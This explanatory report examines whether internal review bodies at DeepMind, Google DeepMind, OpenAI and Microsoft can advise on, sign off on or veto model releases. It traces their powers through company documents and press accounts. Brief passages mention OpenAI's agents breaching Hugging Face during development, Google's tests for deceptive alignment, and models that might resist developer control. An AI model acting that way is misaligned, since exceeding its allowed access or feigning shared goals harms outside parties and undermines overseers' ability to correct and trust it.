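# Internal review bodies at DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft with power over model releases

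## What is an internal release review, and which bodies are in question?

An internal release review is a check that a company runs on its own AI model, or on a product built around the model, before the public can use it. The committee that runs the check is a release review body. Its members are usually staff from research, engineering, security and policy, and sometimes senior executives or board members. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and uses OpenAI's models in its own software, have all set up such bodies. Some of these committees formally had the power to hold a model back.

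How much such a committee matters depends partly on whether anyone outside the company also reviews the model. In November 2026, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models, even as technology companies called for independent assessment and more government oversight. Where no outsider has to approve a release, the company's own committee may be the last group able to object before users get the model.

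### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model by adjusting a very large set of internal numerical values until the model predicts its training data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Staff then test what it can do, including things it should not do. This includes red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

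OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides model development and deployment into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from the outside world. In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, people and organisations outside OpenAI get access. OpenAI says it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

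External deployment has its own steps. Microsoft described them for Bing Chat, for example, in a paper prepared for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Bing Chat was a search chatbot that ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. According to the paper, testers first probed the underlying model together with OpenAI. A mixed team of experts then attacked the finished application over many rounds before Microsoft opened a limited preview. Microsoft widened access in increments so that it could fix problems before more people encountered them. It calls a live test of a feature on a limited share of users a "flight".

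A review can happen at any of these points, and its timing affects what it can catch. A review of the bare model examines what the model is capable of, while a review of the product examines the model together with its filters, instructions and limits on conversation length, which may or may not make a risky model tolerable. Microsoft described both kinds, with a joint review with OpenAI before a model's first release or its use in a further product, followed by a separate Microsoft review of the product itself.

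The timing of these reviews has become more contentious, because a committee that meets only in the week before a launch cannot prevent harm that a model causes during development. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge while developers are still building the systems. OpenAI reached a similar view after its own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and now thinks that frontier training should run without live internet access.

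### Advice, sign-off and veto

Companies use "review" and "approval" loosely, and the words can refer to three quite different powers. A hypothetical case shows the differences. A company plans to launch a medical chatbot on Monday. On the Friday before, its five-person review committee finds that the chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug.

If the committee can only give advice, it can recommend a delay, but the head of product can disagree and launch the model anyway without breaking any rule.

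If the company requires sign-off, the committee can withhold its approval on the launch checklist. But if the head of product then persuades the chief executive to waive the requirement, the chatbot still launches on Monday. The committee has forced a conversation at a higher level, and perhaps created a written record, but it has not stopped the launch.

If the committee holds a veto, neither the head of product nor the chief executive can override its refusal. The company cannot release the chatbot until it fixes the dosage problem or the committee changes its mind.

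A committee's sign-off is a veto only if nothing can ship without it. If the chief executive can bypass the committee but a product manager cannot, the committee has a veto over launches that only the product manager wants, and a weaker power over launches that the chief executive wants.

The companies' descriptions often leave unclear whether a review body must approve a release or only advises on it. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) wrote in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee (IRC) "endorsed" a set of releases of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. "Endorsed" could mean that the IRC gave a required approval or just a favorable opinion. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the later Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) as "advising and partnering with" research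 and product teams, which sounds like an advisory role but does not rule out a stronger one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, is clearer. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them.

### Five questions about a review body's power

A committee's title and the verbs used to describe its role reveal little about its power, so it helps to ask the same questions of each one: what triggers a review, who appoints the members, what evidence they see, who can overrule them, and what happens if somebody ignores them. Some of these questions overlap with *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' safety policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The elements it lists include the timing of tests, the conditions for halting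 development, and accountability.

A trigger is the condition that makes a review compulsory, and it matters because a committee cannot stop a release that nobody brings to it. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that would send a model to their joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) before release. OpenAI's own framework has two such levels. A model that reaches "High" must not be released until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Applying thresholds still requires people to run the tests, judge the results and decide what counts as a release. Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 in India in late 2022 raised that last question. DeepMind's IRC met every two weeks. A regular meeting does not depend on a measured threshold,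 but it can review only the projects that reach its agenda.

How members are appointed matters because they may have to disappoint the people who decide their careers. Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King, chaired the RSC together. Google DeepMind (2025) also described an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, which makes recommendations on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that broadly matches or exceeds human ability. All three are insiders. The IRC drew on rotating experts, including machine-learning researchers, ethicists and security engineers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is somewhat separate from management and consists of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and attends the company's board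 only as a non-voting observer.

The teams whose work is under review usually supply the evidence. For the joint safety board, staff at Microsoft and OpenAI prepared detailed files on how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, with outside evaluations "as appropriate". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's SAG works from one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on whether the safeguards work. A careful committee can still reach the wrong decision if the tests behind these documents were weak, so METR includes "full capability elicitation" in its list, meaning that testers try hard enough not to underestimate the model. Kumari describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic, a rival developer, warned that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real conversations.

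DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, biosecurity, ethics and other fields before publishing AlphaFold's predictions, and their advice changed the release. The company had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to include them and label the confidence clearly. This is DeepMind's own account, and the experts largely favoured releasing the scientific tool, so the case is weak evidence of how the committee would have handled a product that executives badly wanted and reviewers feared.

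At OpenAI, the SAG recommends, leadership decides, and the SSC oversees leadership's decisions, though "oversees" leaves unclear whether it can overrule them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has contested OpenAI's corporate restructuring, wrote that the SSC "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the company's actions, including the power to halt a model's release. The group treats this power as real on paper and wants to see it used. OpenAI's first framework, as *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes it, made leadership the decision-maker but had the SAG send its reports to leadership and the directors at the same time, so the directors did not have to rely on the chief executive's summary.

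The consequences of ignoring a committee are the hardest part to find in the companies' descriptions. Microsoft's 2023 passage on the joint safety board sets out no penalty for a team that skips the review, and neither does Google DeepMind's page on the RSC. A company could enforce the review by building the approval into its release software, so that engineers cannot switch a model on without it, by disciplining staff who go around the committee, or by writing the review into a contract with a partner. If it does none of these, a rule against shipping early depends on the goodwill of the people who want to ship quickly.

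### Who owns, governs and licenses what

A company's review committee has only the authority the company gives it, and the company can take that authority away. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, for a price that Bove (2023) put at $500 million in *Sam Altman … says the A.I. future is both awesome and terrifying*. Since then, DeepMind's review bodies have operated inside a subsidiary, and Google can reorganise them. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation.

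Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled that subsidiary. The nonprofit's board could therefore dismiss the chief executive of a fast-growing business in the name of a mission to benefit humanity. It used that power to fire Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

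Outsiders have disputed how much control the nonprofit kept. Bove, drawing on Fortune reporters who had seen the documents for Microsoft's 2023 investment, wrote that OpenAI would effectively hand control to Microsoft until Microsoft had earned back its money and more. After Altman's return, the *Scientific American* opinion article *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the nonprofit board "entirely subordinate" to him. Both are interpretations of who held power in practice, and neither contradicts OpenAI's account of its formal structure.

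That structure changed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as returns. At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation can appoint and replace the Group's directors regardless of its share of the equity. According to Not For Private Gain, only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also remove them. The SSC stayed with the Foundation.

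Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Its stake came with rights to OpenAI's technology, and those rights matter at least as much as the shares for release reviews. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its technology short of AGI, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". On that account, OpenAI could still keep a model from Microsoft by declining to license it.

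In September 2020 OpenAI (2020) licensed its GPT-3 language model to Microsoft for Microsoft's products and services. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, although OpenAI kept selling software developers access to GPT-3 through its own service. Bove reported that by January 2023 Microsoft had invested $3 billion in OpenAI and was reportedly adding another $10 billion. According to Microsoft (2025), the October 2025 agreement extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that the licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

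An OpenAI model can reach the public through OpenAI's products or through Microsoft's. A refusal inside OpenAI stops OpenAI's own launch, but whether it also stops Microsoft's depends on the licence terms and on any procedure that binds both companies. The joint safety board, whose processes OpenAI and Microsoft established in 2021, covered both companies.

### The bodies

Each entry below summarizes a body's power as the company, or in one case a critic, has publicly described it. "Active by" gives a date when the body was already working, and is used where its founding date is less clear. The SAG's starting date is that of OpenAI's first framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gives as 18 December 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework,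 so OpenAI's arrangements may change again.

| Company | Body | Years | Stated power | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Institutional Review Committee (IRC) | Active by 2021 | Evaluates projects, papers and collaborations; endorsed the AlphaFold releases | Kavukcuoglu and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Active by 2025 | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles; advises teams | Google DeepMind |
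| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Active by 2025 | Recommends safety measures against extreme risks | Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint safety board | From 2021 | Reviews models above agreed capability thresholds before release | Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Council | Active by 2023 | Brings senior leaders together to settle difficult questions on responsible AI | Microsoft |
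| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | From December 2023 | Recommends safeguards and whether to deploy; leadership decides | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Active by 2025 | Governs safety and security practices across OpenAI; can halt a release, on the campaign group's reading | OpenAI; Not For Private Gain |

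## Could DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee block a release?

DeepMind's founders were bargaining over who should control their technology years before the company publicly described the IRC. When Google bought the laboratory in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of DeepMind's AI, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017). The public learned of the promise only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board, though he said he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

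Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, confirmed to reporters in January 2016 that the company had convened its ethics board, and said the board's main purpose for the moment was to educate its members. DeepMind would not name the members or say what they discussed. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defended the silence, arguing that a board concerned with long-term questions should take the time to do its work well. If the members were still learning the subject in 2016, they were probably not ruling on individual releases, though outsiders could not check.

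In 2019 *DeepMind and Google*, an article by the journalist Hodson in The Economist's magazine 1843, described much stronger powers for the board. It reported that the two companies had signed a contract before the sale, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever DeepMind created it. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. The agreement would have legally constrained Google, but it applied to a technology that did not yet exist. On Hodson's description, it gave the board no say over the models DeepMind was releasing in the meantime. That description rests on one anonymous person familiar with the deal, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

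The founders also wanted more legal independence. They considered a structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI, but the talks failed. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report from May of that year, which cites people familiar with the matter. They said Hassabis told staff on a video call in April that the negotiations were over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* identifies the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board.

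DeepMind had some leverage in these negotiations, but little of it was financial. It lost £282 million in 2017, Hodson reported, and much of Hassabis's influence came from the loyalty of researchers whom Google did not want to lose to a competitor. A review committee made up of a chief executive's employees cannot match his threat to leave and take talented people with him.

### The health reviewers

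DeepMind's most open attempt at oversight was a panel of unpaid outsiders, recruited in 2016 to monitor DeepMind Health. This division made Streams, an app that helped clinicians at the Royal Free Hospital identify acute kidney injury faster. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, the panel's chair, Huppert, recalled that he and eight colleagues could examine anything except confidential patient data. They could speak freely to the press, had their own budget, and published an annual report that DeepMind Health had no say in. They also hired a security firm to inspect everything from the app's code to the data centre, and published its findings in full, including a few minor failings.

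The reviewers lacked authority. Huppert calls the panel a sort of watchdog that gave advice and drew public attention to problems, and he describes no power to stop a product. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017 because he worried that the panel was window-dressing, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. They said that Bracken had asked Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led the health division, to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman scoffed at the idea. A DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had "no recollection" of the incident. Huppert thought that the freedom to criticise DeepMind in public made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected.

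The two men disagreed about whether publicity can substitute for authority. Publicity can embarrass a company into fixing an app already in use. It is much less effective against an imminent launch, because the reviewers must hear about the launch in time and the company must care more about the criticism than the delay.

Accounts also differ on how much the reviewers could see. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote on DeepMind's behalf that the panel had full access to the division's work. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, relaying a 2019 Wall Street Journal report, describes members who questioned both their access to information and the weight of their recommendations. Huppert recalled that because the reviewers had no duty of confidentiality, DeepMind could not tell them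 about matters at Alphabet, Google's parent company, that non-disclosure agreements covered. This partly reconciles the accounts, since the reviewers may well have seen everything inside DeepMind Health and still have known little about the corporate decisions around it.

One of those corporate decisions ended the panel. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the health division would move into Google's health business, and it gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The research side returned to DeepMind and the applied side went to Google Health. Huppert wrote that neither had used an equivalent system of review since.

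### The committee's members and remit

Unlike Huppert's panel, the IRC drew its members from disciplines within DeepMind and published no annual report. Information about the committee's working methods therefore comes from DeepMind itself, chiefly from a September 2022 account by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues.

At one meeting every two weeks, the committee would have met about 26 times a year. It was responsible for reviewing projects, papers and collaborations. If reviewers see a project early, they can change its direction before the team has spent a year on it. A paper usually reaches them when the results exist and the researchers want credit for them, so an objection is more disruptive. Collaborations also raise the question of what a partner might do with DeepMind's work.

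Policy professionals and safety experts also sat on the committee. Its rotating membership would have brought in new expertise and made it harder for one research group to cultivate friendly reviewers. Rotation can also weaken a committee, because members who serve briefly have less time to learn a project's history or build the standing to oppose a senior colleague. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not say how long a term lasted or who chose the members.

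They are more specific about what the members did. Reviewers identified ways to spread the benefits of a technology, picked out projects that needed outside consultation, and would "suggest areas of research and applications to change or slow". The last of these comes closest to blocking a release, but it describes only a suggestion. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), based on an email interview with chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, reports that the committee meets regularly to discuss the same matters. Neither account mentions a vote, a required approval or a way to appeal.

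The committee could cite DeepMind's written Operating Principles, which list areas the company will not pursue, including weapons, certain kinds of surveillance, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. If a reviewer thinks a project amounts to a weapon, they can point to the rule, and the project's leader then has to argue that it does not apply. Most releases are less clear-cut. Deciding whether a general-purpose model is "likely to cause overall harm" requires weighing benefits and risks, and a chief executive may find the reviewers' judgement no more persuasive than that of the team that built the model.

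Researchers complained to Hodson that they had to get through layers of internal approval before submitting work to conferences and journals. Since research papers were DeepMind's main products, this was a form of release control, and apparently an effective one, because researchers resented it. However, Hodson does not name the IRC when describing these approvals, and he reports that they were partly for public relations, as DeepMind feared that careless publication would scare people with the prospect of AGI. Managers could have run these checks without giving the IRC any power over them.

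### AlphaFold

The committee's best-documented decision concerned AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. These shapes help biologists understand what a protein does and how a drug might act on it. Finding a single structure used to take many months or years, according to Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, quoted in TNW.

In 2020, DeepMind's team was preparing AlphaFold for CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have only just discovered. The staff realised that AlphaFold might solve the prediction problem and began to ask what would follow if it did. They were cautious at first because somebody might use the predictions to cause harm, deliberately or by accident, and AlphaFold might become more dangerous in combination with other technologies, including ones not yet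 invented. A release would also be hard to undo, because anyone could copy the code and the predictions once they were public.

DeepMind's own staff lacked expertise in much of this, so it consulted outside specialists, whose advice pushed it towards openness. The discussions persuaded DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, given the many practical barriers, but that future advances would need their own careful evaluation. Many of the specialists argued strongly for free and widespread access. They also worried that a powerful new tool might widen the gap between rich and poor areas of research, and urged DeepMind to give hands-on help to people working on neglected tropical diseases.

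Their advice to keep the low-confidence predictions turned out to be scientifically useful. According to TNW, a low-confidence prediction is a good indication that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape to predict.

The IRC then endorsed a package of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open-source code, and soon afterwards added an online notebook that let anybody enter a protein sequence and get a structure. It also built a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body, which opened in July 2021 with more than 350,000 predictions, including the whole set of human proteins, according to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*. The database had grown to over 200 million predictions by September 2022. DeepMind also formed partnerships with groups working on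 Chagas disease, leishmaniasis and enzymes that break down plastic. At that point DeepMind knew of no misuse.

The committee's contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that "we" sought outside advice, and they mention the IRC only when it endorses the result. They do not explain whether the committee ordered the consultation, set conditions, or received a finished plan that already had wide support. They also do not mention intermediate options, such as giving access only to vetted researchers, so it is unclear whether anyone on the committee argued for one. They describe AlphaFold as more complex than most DeepMind projects. A routine paper probably received far less attention, so the consultation with 30 specialists is not good evidence of the committee's normal practice.

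### Google's review above the committee

Google had its own review process, built around the AI Principles it published in June 2018. Six months later it described three review groups: a responsible innovation team that made initial assessments, a set of senior experts from across Alphabet, and a council of senior executives that handled the hardest decisions.

Google later described its review process in firmer language than DeepMind used about the IRC. Any team could ask for advice, and the reviewers also regularly examined research papers and product ideas. They weighed benefits against harms, consulted specialists in privacy, security and fairness, and then decided whether Google should pursue the application. The executive council made decisions that might affect several products. The reviewers treated earlier decisions as precedents.

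Google had also held back a product. Its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reports that in 2018 the company affirmed that it would not release general-purpose facial recognition software for other developers to build on, despite the potential business. But the decision was Google's, and its account does not show whether any product leader fought for the release and lost, which would distinguish a veto from an agreed company policy.

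The process could also miss projects. In late 2018 Business Insider reported that Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, was not among the 100 projects that Google said it had reviewed. Google did not immediately explain why, though it may not have classed a search engine as an AI project. Even so, one of the company's most controversial products did not go through a review meant to handle difficult ethical questions. The pressure on Dragonfly came from elsewhere. By then, The Intercept had reported that Google would probably halt it over privacy concerns about the data behind it.

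It is unclear how far this process reached into DeepMind before 2021. After Hassabis's announcement that year, DeepMind's work had at least two possible layers of review, the IRC inside the laboratory and the board of Google executives above it. That board may have been the council Google described in 2018. The extra layer could have made a risky release less likely, since a second group could now object, but it did not strengthen the IRC itself. Google owned DeepMind, so its executives could presumably approve something the IRC disliked. The IRC's remit also covered DeepMind's work but not Google's products, so a Google team that built a product on published DeepMind research would have had no evident reason to bring it to the IRC.

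### Refusals that outsiders would not see

The available descriptions do not establish that the IRC had a veto. Its reviewers could give advice, and they may also have had to sign off on releases, which is one reading of "endorsed". But Kavukcuoglu and colleagues never write that a project needed the committee's approval to go ahead, or say who could overrule it. Hassabis and his fellow executives most likely could, as could Google's leadership above them, because managers keep any authority they have not formally given away.

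DeepMind's account names no project that the committee refused or delayed. It says members "regularly" suggested changing or slowing work, but how many teams followed that advice is unknown.

The lack of a named refusal is weak evidence that the committee never refused a project. A project that a committee stops produces no paper or launch for outsiders to notice. Hodson found that current and former researchers would talk only anonymously because of strict non-disclosure agreements. DeepMind also chose which case to publish, and it picked what it called one of its "most complex and rewarding projects".

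A year with no publicly known refusals would not show outsiders whether the committee was powerful or useless. It could have turned down several projects that DeepMind kept confidential, or turned down none because teams that expected a refusal had already dropped their riskiest ideas. In both cases the committee would have been powerful. It would have been useless if it had approved everything without much thought.

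To tell whether the IRC could block a release, outsiders would need to know how many projects it reviewed, how often it attached conditions, and above all what happened when a senior leader wanted to release something and the committee objected. DeepMind could disclose much of this without revealing technical secrets, as Google did when it publicised its decision on facial recognition.

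## Who approves model releases at Google DeepMind since 2023?

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, and put DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis in charge. Google said the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Competition also played a part in the merger. The launch of ChatGPT had caught Google off guard, according to the Reuters report *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* in Business Standard.

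After the merger, a refusal by DeepMind's reviewers could hold up a product that Google needed to compete. The merged unit built Gemini, the family of models that runs Google's chatbot and that Google sells to other companies. The IRC's best-known case, by contrast, was a scientific tool that almost every outside expert wanted released.

By the end of 2023, the review body was called the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety*, a 2023 article based on an interview with Lila Ibrahim, still described the IRC as meeting regularly. But the RSC met before the first Gemini release in December 2023 to learn how to interpret the safety test results it was about to receive, according to the Google DeepMind paper *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024). The change therefore probably happened during 2023. It may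 have been little more than a renaming, because Google DeepMind calls the RSC "longstanding" and gives it a nearly identical remit. The RSC reviews research, projects and collaborations, while the IRC reviewed projects, papers and collaborations.

The review standard did change. The IRC could cite DeepMind's own Operating Principles, while the RSC, which Ibrahim chairs with Helen King, judges work against Google's AI Principles. Google revised those principles in 2025. The parent company can therefore change the rules the council applies, including by removing a sentence that a reviewer had relied on to oppose a project.

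Google DeepMind also has an AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, with a narrower role. It works with the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) to protect the company's processes, systems and research against extreme risks from powerful future AI. The RSC would handle a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, while a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, or that might resist its developers' control, would presumably concern both groups. Google DeepMind does not explain which group would prevail if they disagreed.

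### What reaches the reviewers

Two Google model cards, which are short documents about a model's uses, limits and test results, describe the review process in some detail and in almost identical words. They are the *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card*, dated 15 April 2025, and the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, dated the following day.

The RSC first reviews a model during development, when it reads initial ethics and safety assessments of any new capabilities and gives the developers feedback. At this stage it can still get the model changed easily, for instance by asking for different training data or an extra filter.

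The developers run their own tests during and after training and compare the results with those of an older model. Specialist teams also red-team the model, and automated systems do the same on a larger scale. This work helps the developers improve the model, but it is weak evidence for a release decision because developers who know the test questions can train the model to answer them.

A group outside the model's development team runs what Google calls assurance evaluations. These check whether the model follows Google's content policies and look for risks specific to text, images or other kinds of input. The evaluators keep their prompts secret from the developers and share only general findings with them. Google runs these tests on every model before deciding on its release and sends the results to the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC).

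The council reviews the model. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on its image generator, describes further safety evaluations of each application that uses a model. It also describes internal model cards, which record performance and safety measurements in a standard form so that reviewers can compare models.

The cards contain one example of unfavourable evidence. In the assurance evaluations, the Gemini 2.0 models broke Google's content policies less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro in most respects, but tended to do slightly worse when they responded to images with text. In the developers' automated tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash's image-to-text violations also rose by 1.5 percentage points. Google released the model and reported that violation rates remained low overall. Releasing it may well have been sensible, since improvements in other categories can outweigh a small regression in one.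 But Google did not report whether any member of the RSC objected, or whether the council asked for extra safeguards as a condition of its agreement.

### What the Frontier Safety Framework adds

The developers and evaluators also test models under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for severe risks. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists four areas of testing: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; machine-learning research, where a capable model could speed up the development of more dangerous ones; and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals.

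For these risks Google sets Critical Capability Levels, which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines as thresholds at which a model's capabilities, "if unmitigated, could pose severe risks". The framework is a trigger in the sense used earlier, because Google has to consider safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. The definition does not forbid releasing such a model, so somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

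Google tries to detect a dangerous capability before a model fully acquires it. In a report to the OECD, which collects such disclosures from AI companies, Google described "early warning evaluations" and a safety buffer between the model's measured ability and the threshold. If the results are unclear, Google may run more tests or bring in expert outside evaluators. For example, if a model can complete most steps of a cyberattack but still fails at the hardest one, an early warning test should prompt Google to start preparing safeguards, since waiting for the model to succeed at the whole attack could leave too little time.

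Google assessed Gemini 3, which it released in November 2025, under a revised framework. Google had added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to systematically and substantially manipulate users in ways that someone could use to cause severe harm. Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to the model, obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other independent evaluators, and published a report on "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy".

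In its summary of that decision, Google does not identify who "we" were. The outside testers contributed evidence, but Google does not describe them as having any power to refuse approval. The sign-off presumably came from whichever body approved the release of Gemini 3 as a whole, and Google has described that body differently over time.

### "Make", "inform" and "approve"

The first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), described risk assessments and evaluations that "inform deployment decisions", a phrase that leaves open who made those decisions. In August 2024, Google wrote in *Imagen 3* that the RSC reviews a model's performance before launch "to make release decisions". Both model cards of April 2025 said that the RSC had reviewed the assurance results "and made release decisions".

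In July 2025, *Gemini 2.5* stated that the RSC reviews the results "and informs release decisions". The April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, a model in the same family, has a nearly identical sentence with a different verb in place of "informs".

This is a large change because a council that makes release decisions has at least the power to sign off on releases, while one that informs those decisions may only be able to advise.

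Google may have taken the decision away from the RSC between April and July. Or the RSC may never have made the final decision, and the later wording may correct an overstatement. The change may also be careless drafting by teams that adapt old text for each new document. A deliberate edit is somewhat more likely given that the writer kept the sentence's structure and replaced the word that mattered, but this is weak evidence, and Google's documents don't explain the change.

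Even the stronger wording does not show that the RSC has a veto. Google never wrote that the chief executive of Google DeepMind, or Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, had to accept the RSC's decision. A company can honestly say that a committee makes release decisions even if the chief executive overrules it in rare cases.

In its *Progress Report* of February 2026, Google wrote that its model launches go to another body, "Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases". This is the clearest statement of approval power in any of these documents. It also fits the wording of July 2025. If the RSC only informs release decisions, some other group has to make them, and the forum would be that group.

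The passage on governance bodies names the forum but not the RSC. That alone does not mean that Google had abolished the council. The report covers the whole company, and its foreword is by Laurie Richardson, who heads trust and safety at Google, so it may have left out a body that operates inside one unit. Google DeepMind's website still listed the RSC, with the same two chairs, in late November 2026. The forum could be a separate group that receives the council's advice, which fits the July 2025 wording best, but Google has not confirmed this. It could also be a new name for the council's release meetings, or a body that has taken over the council's work on models and left it with research and collaborations.

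Google doesn't name the forum's members or chair in that passage, and who they are matters more than the title. If most members are responsible for shipping Gemini, the forum's approval is an ordinary management decision accompanied by a safety report. Approval would be much harder to get if the RSC's chairs were members and any one of them could refuse it.

Google reviews products that use the models separately, through what it calls "launch infrastructure", central reviews by risk experts, and forums for particular kinds of application. The launch infrastructure may include a software lock that makes a review difficult to skip, but Google describes this infrastructure only for applications and gives no comparable detail for models.

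The same report describes an AGI Futures Council, whose name is easily confused with that of the AGI Safety Council. The Safety Council, Legg's group, consists of people inside the laboratory and deals with extreme risks from AI systems. The Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board to consider the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI, including safety and security, scientific projects, the spread of benefits and international standards.

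The Futures Council makes recommendations to the board and to management. Google presents it as a complement to the launch reviews, so it probably does not examine individual models. Some directors regularly hear about AI risk through the council, which might make them easier to persuade if a reviewer thought management was about to release a dangerous model. But the reviewer would need a way to reach them before the launch, and Google describes no such channel.

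### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders learn about these reviews mainly from model cards and technical reports, so publishing them late also delays any outside check on the reviewers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, while claiming that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins".

Google had promised more openness than that in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risk assessments. Critics also cited pledges Google made in 2023 at the White House and in an international code of conduct. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had completed its development and assurance evaluations before the release, and that documentation was "forthcoming".

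The six-page card came out about three weeks after the release. In it, Google listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests but gave no results from them, and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and the episode worrisome. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller technical report once the final version of the model was fully available.

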